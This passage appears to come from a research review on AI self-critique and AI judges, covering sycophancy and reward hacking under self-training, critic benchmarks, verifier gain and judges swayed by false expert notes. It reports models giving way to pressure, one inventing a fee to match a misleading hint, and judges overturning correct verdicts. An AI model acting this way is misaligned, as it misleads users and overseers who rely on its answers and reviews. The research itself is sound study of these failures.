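Self-assessment therefore didn't strengthen every fault. Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a simple, stable habit, whereas reward hacking takes many forms and breaks down more easily. A review may also fail to help because the user's wrong answer is still in the context and can mislead the model again.

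The evidence on sycophancy is suggestive but not strong. The rate fell in 6 of 27 runs with self-refinement and 7 of 27 with self-rewarding, but neither result was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Across all seven methods, it fell in 43 of 174 runs, which would be very unlikely by chance if the runs were independent. However, many runs started from the same faulty models, and the test counts runs with no change as increases. Neither self-refinement nor self-rewarding was significantly worse than plain self-training in direct comparisons.

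### Replies and safeguards

Ordinary training before self-assessment may prevent much of the harm. Averaged over five methods, including the two based on self-assessment, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 in the version already trained to follow instructions. Africa and Mani therefore recommend dealing with stable faults such as sycophancy first, then testing for faults again afterwards, especially when model size changes. In a small trial with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking rose by 23.0 points instead of falling.

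Another safeguard, an outside judge, may not be enough. When a separate reward model chose among the faulty model's answers, sycophancy still rose by 1.5 points on average and fell in only 2 of 20 runs. A judge can't choose an honest answer if the model offers only sycophantic ones. Constitutional AI's revision step can produce a new reply, and people can inspect and change its written principles, but the model still has to interpret them.

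Barak and colleagues argue that sharing weights could even be an advantage. While confessing, the model has access to the internal computations behind its answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. An outside critic doesn't have this access. They propose testing this by comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's. If shared weights help, the model should confess more accurately about its own answers.

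## Tests that count false alarms and missed errors

Training can make a critic stricter or more lenient without making it better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide this. If 90% of the answers in a test are right, a critic that approves everything scores 90% while missing every error.

### Scoring right and wrong answers separately

The table shows five invented critics on such a test.

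| Critic | Right answers upheld | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 90.2% | 33.2% |
| Even-handed | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.4% |
| Harsh | 20% | 98% | 27.8% | 33.2% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

SCRIT's error-location scores use the harmonic mean. For two rates a and b, this is 2ab/(a + b), which stays close to the lower rate. *ProcessBench*, a 2024 test of finding the first wrong step in a maths solution, combines its two accuracies the same way.

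The harmonic mean gives the lenient and harsh critics the same score, so a reader still needs both rates to know which way a critic errs. It also ranks the coin toss above the lenient critic, even though 53% of the answers that the lenient critic faults are wrong, compared with 10% of all answers. Guessing is less of a problem on *ProcessBench*, because the critic has to say where the first error is.

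In the 2026 proof-grading results of Kong and colleagues, GPT-5.5, a fairly current model, rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs and, judging from the published counts, accepted about 80% of the valid ones. The harmonic mean of these two rates is about 76%, but it falls to about 65% if we count only the rejections whose reasons matched the experts'.

### Scoring a critique by the correction it leads to

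*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a critic credit only if its corrected solution reaches the known answer. The critic's verdict doesn't count, because it can be right for a bad reason. The team that developed SCRIT released the test in January 2025.

To support this choice, they had people rate critiques from an older test that scores verdicts. The raters considered 30.1% of the critiques poor, and most of these had the right verdict. But the raters approved of 78% of the critiques with wrong verdicts and 68% of those with right ones. It's hard to see how a good critique could so often reach the wrong verdict, so the raters may have been judging something else, such as thoroughness.

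In the self-critique part of the test, six models answered questions from eight benchmarks and then critiqued their own solutions. The last column leaves out GPQA and MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and maths questions.

| Model | First answers | After self-critique | Change | Change on the other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0% | 51.7% | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9% | 57.1% | −1.8 | +0.2 |
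| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 67.6% | 62.5% | −5.1 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0% | 61.0% | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6% | 54.1% | −4.6 | −1.5 |
| o1-mini | 59.3% | 62.6% | +3.3 | +12.9 |

Tang and colleagues conclude that self-critique remained hard for even the best models of the time, except o1-mini. But the averages depend heavily on two benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-72B fell from 86.3% to 50.7% on MMLU-STEM and barely changed elsewhere. Tang and colleagues attribute such drops to the specialised knowledge these questions need. A drop that steep could also mean that the model stopped answering in the expected form, for instance by writing out a value instead of choosing a letter. Most of SCRIT's gain in self-critique also came from MMLU-STEM.

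The gain for o1-mini is suspect for a similar reason. Its first answers scored 68.1% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 20.1% on college maths. Llama scored 88.6% and 40.1%. A reasoning model shouldn't do that badly, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of o1-mini's first answers. After self-critique, o1-mini scored 87.5% and 44.1%, close to the other models' first-attempt scores.

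In a second part of the test, the models critiqued other models' solutions, and half of these solutions were right. Tang and colleagues preferred wrong solutions from strong models, because their more detailed reasoning gives a critic more to examine. They preferred right solutions from weak models, because these often contain doubtful steps that make them harder to judge. Leaving every solution unchanged would score 50%, and the six models scored between 55.1% and 65.6% overall. On GPQA, however, all six scored below 50%, so their critiques made the results worse.

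Four of the six also did worse when critiquing a solution than when solving the same questions from scratch. GPT-4o scored 55.1% with a solution to critique and 58.6% without one. A critic can therefore get much of its score by ignoring the solution and starting again. Tang and colleagues tried to discourage this with the wording of the prompt and a later check. Their scoring also misses some false alarms, because a critique that faults a sound step still gets full credit if the final answer stays right.

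### Faulting a correct action

Over-critiquing can do more harm when a model takes actions as well as answering questions. Suppose an agent emails its team and the mail tool confirms delivery. If the agent then wrongly decides it made a mistake and sends the email again, the team gets it twice.

Huang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CRITICTOOL*, call this "over-reflection". They collected correct records of models using tools such as email, search and maps, then had GPT-4o write versions with a mistake in the last step. The model being tested reads one of these records and should name the type of error if there is one, or otherwise go on to the next step.

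Their detection score combines results from both kinds of record. With equal numbers of each, a model could score 80% by catching every error but faulting 40% of the correct calls, or by missing 40% of the errors but faulting none of the correct calls. The paper reports that weaker models tended to over-reflect but doesn't say how often.

The results for missed errors are more informative because the paper breaks them down by type, and the table gives the scores for recognising each one.

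| Mistake | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable tool | 23.4% | 10.2% | 36.9% |
| Tool that doesn't exist | 97.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Wrong parameter name | 79.7% | 93.2% | 95.4% |
| Wrong parameter value | 86.2% | 94.1% | 97.0% |

Calling a tool that doesn't exist produces an error message, and using the wrong parameters often does too, but an unsuitable tool with valid inputs returns a normal-looking result. Much of what looks like self-critique in the last three rows may therefore be the ability to read an error message. When GPT-4o started with an unsuitable tool, it still chose the right one at the next step in 59.2% of cases. It often corrected the mistake without reporting it, and a test that scored only verdicts would count those cases as missed errors.

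All of these models date from 2024. Huang and colleagues also give each model an overall score, but recognising errors makes up only a fifth of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a higher detection score than GPT-4o (81.6% against 78.7%) but a much lower overall score (55.8% against 69.0%), largely because it often kept retrying a tool that was out of service.

### Keeping right answers and fixing wrong ones

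Revisions can be scored separately, just as verdicts can. *Confidence v.s. Critique* splits self-correction into two abilities. "Confidence" is the share of right answers that a model keeps after reviewing them, and "critique" is the share of wrong answers that it turns into right ones. In the notation of the break-even formula, these are 1 − h and g. Some models were confident and others critical. Changing the prompt, or the worked examples in it, tended to raise one ability and lower the other. Fine-tuning on reorganised training data, however, improved both compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

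Chang and Geng (2026), in *RAudit*, found a similar trade-off when they changed only the tone of the critiques. An auditor model that isn't given the right answer checks whether a model's reasoning supports its conclusion, and the model then revises its answer. A model's "paranoia rate" is the share of its right answers that it abandons. The table shows totals for five models on questions about cause and effect, with GPT-4o as the auditor.

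| Tone of the critique | Right answers spoiled (of 518) | Wrong answers fixed (of 612) | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite | 100 | 154 | +54 |
| Stern | 149 | 188 | +39 |

The stern critiques fixed 34 more wrong answers but turned 49 more right answers wrong. GPT-3.5 did worst, since stern critiques made it lose more right answers without correcting any more wrong ones.

On GSM8K, where the researchers first gave the models a wrong hint about the answer, the stern tone seemed to work better. Polite critiques spoiled 88 right answers and stern ones only 32, while the number of fixes was about the same. But this comparison doesn't isolate tone, because the polite auditor sometimes argued for the hint. In one case, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had correctly worked out that a house would cost $9,500 more than the buyer's budget. The auditor asked whether the hint of 11,403 meant that a setup fee was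 missing, and the model invented a fee to match. The GSM8K figures are also inconsistent. The reported accuracies imply that stern critiques produced about 124 more right answers overall, but the counts of changed answers imply only 14.

Reasoning models also review their work without being asked. Kang and colleagues found in *First Try Matters* that most of these reviews leave the answer unchanged. A review should leave a right answer unchanged, but these reviews rarely fixed wrong answers either. Stopping the response once a plausible answer had appeared reduced token use by about a quarter and lowered accuracy slightly.

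### When the choice of judge changes the result

All these measures depend on deciding which answers are right. A program can check a numerical answer, but explanations of cause and effect usually need a judge. Chang and Geng had two models, GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2, grade the same responses. The table shows the number of wrong answers corrected minus the number of right answers made wrong.

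| Model that revised its answers | Judged by GPT-4o | Judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +42 | +36 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +30 | −11 |
| GPT-3.5 | +20 | −10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +11 | −5 |
| GPT-4o | −10 | −42 |

Critiques helped four of the five models when GPT-4o was the judge, but only Llama when GPT-5.2 was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's paranoia rate rose from 17.1% to 33.3% with the change of judge, and Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker judge had failed to detect how readily Claude gives way.

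Counts worked out from the published rates suggest instead that the two judges mainly disagreed about what counts as a right answer. By GPT-4o's grading, Claude spoiled about 29 of its 170 right answers and fixed 59 wrong ones. By GPT-5.2's grading, Claude spoiled about 31 of 93 and fixed 20. The number of spoiled answers hardly changed, but GPT-5.2 accepted far fewer first answers as right and far fewer revisions as improvements. GPT-5.2 is probably more accurate, but confirming that would require comparing both judges with reliable human marks.

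The three reversals could also be due to chance. Chang and Geng describe a set of 1,000 questions, but the totals in their tables match a subset of 226, each critiqued in both tones, which makes 452 revisions per model. Claude's revisions spoiled 31 answers and fixed 20, a gap small enough to be chance in a sample of that size, and the gaps for the other two models were smaller. It is safer to say that the gains disappeared under the stronger judge than that they became losses. Either way, a test that relies on a single judge can be misleading about whether critiques help.

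### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

The evidence so far suggests that sharing weights hinders a model in judging whether an answer is right, although Barak and colleagues suggested it might help a model report on its own conduct. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models judge their own solutions, those of other models in the same family (such as Qwen3) and those of models in different families. The full study covers 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters and nine benchmarks, including maths, logic puzzles and factual questions.

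Their main measure, verifier gain, is the share of approved answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. It estimates how much accuracy would improve if a model kept producing answers until the verifier approved one. If A is the accuracy of the answers, u the share of right answers that the verifier approves and f the share of wrong answers that it approves, then

gain = Au / (Au + (1 − A)f) − A.

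The next table applies this to four invented verifiers when 60% of the answers are right.

| Verifier | Right answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Gain | Average attempts until approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.0 |
| Lenient | 90% | 60% | 9.2 points | 1.3 |
| Stricter | 90% | 30% | 21.8 points | 1.5 |
| Very strict | 45% | 15% | 21.8 points | 3.0 |

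Unlike accuracy, verifier gain doesn't reward approving everything, whatever the base rate. But the last two verifiers have the same gain, even though one rejects more than half of the right answers. The measure mostly captures missed errors. It counts false alarms only as extra attempts, which is reasonable when a model can try again but not when a false alarm leads it to rewrite a good answer.

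Lu and colleagues found the smallest gains when models judged their own answers and the largest when they judged answers from models in other families. Models that were better at solving problems approved a larger share of their own wrong answers. When one model checked another, it was more likely to approve wrong answers if the two models tended to produce similar solutions. In the two Qwen families, training models to reason made them less likely to reject their own right answers but more likely to approve their own wrong ones, so they gained less from checking their own work.

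One explanation is that these models already check their answers as they write. A model that misses an error in one check is likely to miss it in another. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of responses from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Counting phrases is a rough way to measure checking, but the gap is large.

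The advantage of an outside judge may be smaller than these averages suggest. A strong model judging other families sees many answers from weaker models, whose mistakes are easier to spot. Gains are also limited by the number of errors. If 90% of the answers are right, no verifier can gain more than 10 points. A fairer comparison would have a model judge its own answers and an equally capable model from another family judge the same ones. Still, the finding fits what happened to the NVIDIA team at IMO 2026, whose graders all approved a flawed proof that models from other companies rejected.

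Verifiers helped most with maths and logic puzzles and least with factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

### Judges are easier to push towards rejection

By default, models tend to approve too many of their own wrong answers, but a judge can easily be led to reject good work. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (November 2026), Brown, Pahwa and colleagues tested judges that can run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent completed its task. Each judge gave a verdict, then judged the same work again after reading a note that a domain expert had reached the opposite conclusion. The note was therefore false whenever the first verdict was right.

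The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. With the note, every judge reversed some correct verdicts on all five sets of tasks, up to 40% in the worst case. In one example, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived whether or not it saw the note, but when it saw the note, it deferred to the expert and failed the agent.

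On four of the five sets, false notes that the work had failed overturned more correct verdicts than false notes that it had succeeded, so these judges were easier to mislead into rejecting correct work than into accepting flawed work. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, where false notes of success overturned more correct verdicts. Brown and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for this exception. The judges may have seen these well-known problems in training, and the records often contain passing tests, which make it harder to argue that correct work has failed.

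The two directions matter for self-critique because a model often reads a critique before it revises its answer. A critique that confidently reports a flaw resembles the notes that falsely reported failure, and an instruction to find problems may have a similar but weaker effect. In tests with Sonnet 4.6, a note that asserted an error shifted the judge's findings far more than one that only contained a request to check for errors, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Even a remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

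Investigating more did not reliably stop judges from deferring to a wrong note. In 67% to 75% of the Claude judges' harmful reversals, the judge had investigated properly and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. The Claude judges also reversed right verdicts more often when they took more steps to investigate, while the open-weight judges did so less often when they took more steps. The extra steps may not have caused the reversals, since a judge may investigate longer when the evidence and the note conflict.

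The best remedy that Brown and colleagues tried was a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews. With Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, false notes then overturned 5% of right verdicts, down from 18%, but true notes corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how often the judge's first verdict is right. If every note contradicted that verdict, as in the experiment, and the verdict were right 85% of the time, the notes would lower the judge's accuracy by 10.8 points without the instruction and by about 2.5 points with it. If the verdict were right only half the time, the notes would raise accuracy by 6 points without the instruction and by 3.5 points with it.
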